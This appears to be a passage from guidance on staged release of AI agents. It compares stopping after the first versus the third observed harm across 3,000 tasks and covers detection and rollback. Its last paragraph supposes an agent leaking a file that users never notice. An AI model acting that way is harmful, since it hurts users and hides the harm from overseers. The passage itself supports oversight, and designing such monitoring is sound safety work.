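Before the release, the developer has to define the harmful outcome, the number of tasks and the number of harms that will end the trial. Suppose the highest acceptable harm rate is 0.1% and the trial covers 3,000 tasks. If the tasks are independent, the chance of stopping is:

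| True harm rate | Stop at the first harm | Stop at the third harm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | 45% | 2% |
| 0.1% | 95% | 58% |
| 0.3% | More than 99.9% | 99% |

Stopping at the first harm would end nearly half of the trials of an agent whose rate of harm is a fifth of the limit. Stopping at the third harm avoids most of these false alarms but often passes an agent right at the limit. An agent that finishes the trial with two harms could have a true rate of about 0.2%. The stricter rule is therefore better for irreversible harm, and the looser one may be acceptable for harm that can be undone, such as a cancelled meeting. The developer can apply either rule after every task, since the table already accounts for stopping at any point.

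The rule works only if somebody notices the harm. Users may never find out that an agent leaked a file, so the developer needs to check the logs of tool calls as well as user complaints. The developer can also reverse the change only if the old version is still available. If the provider is about to withdraw the old host model, the developer needs another fallback, such as switching off the affected tools.
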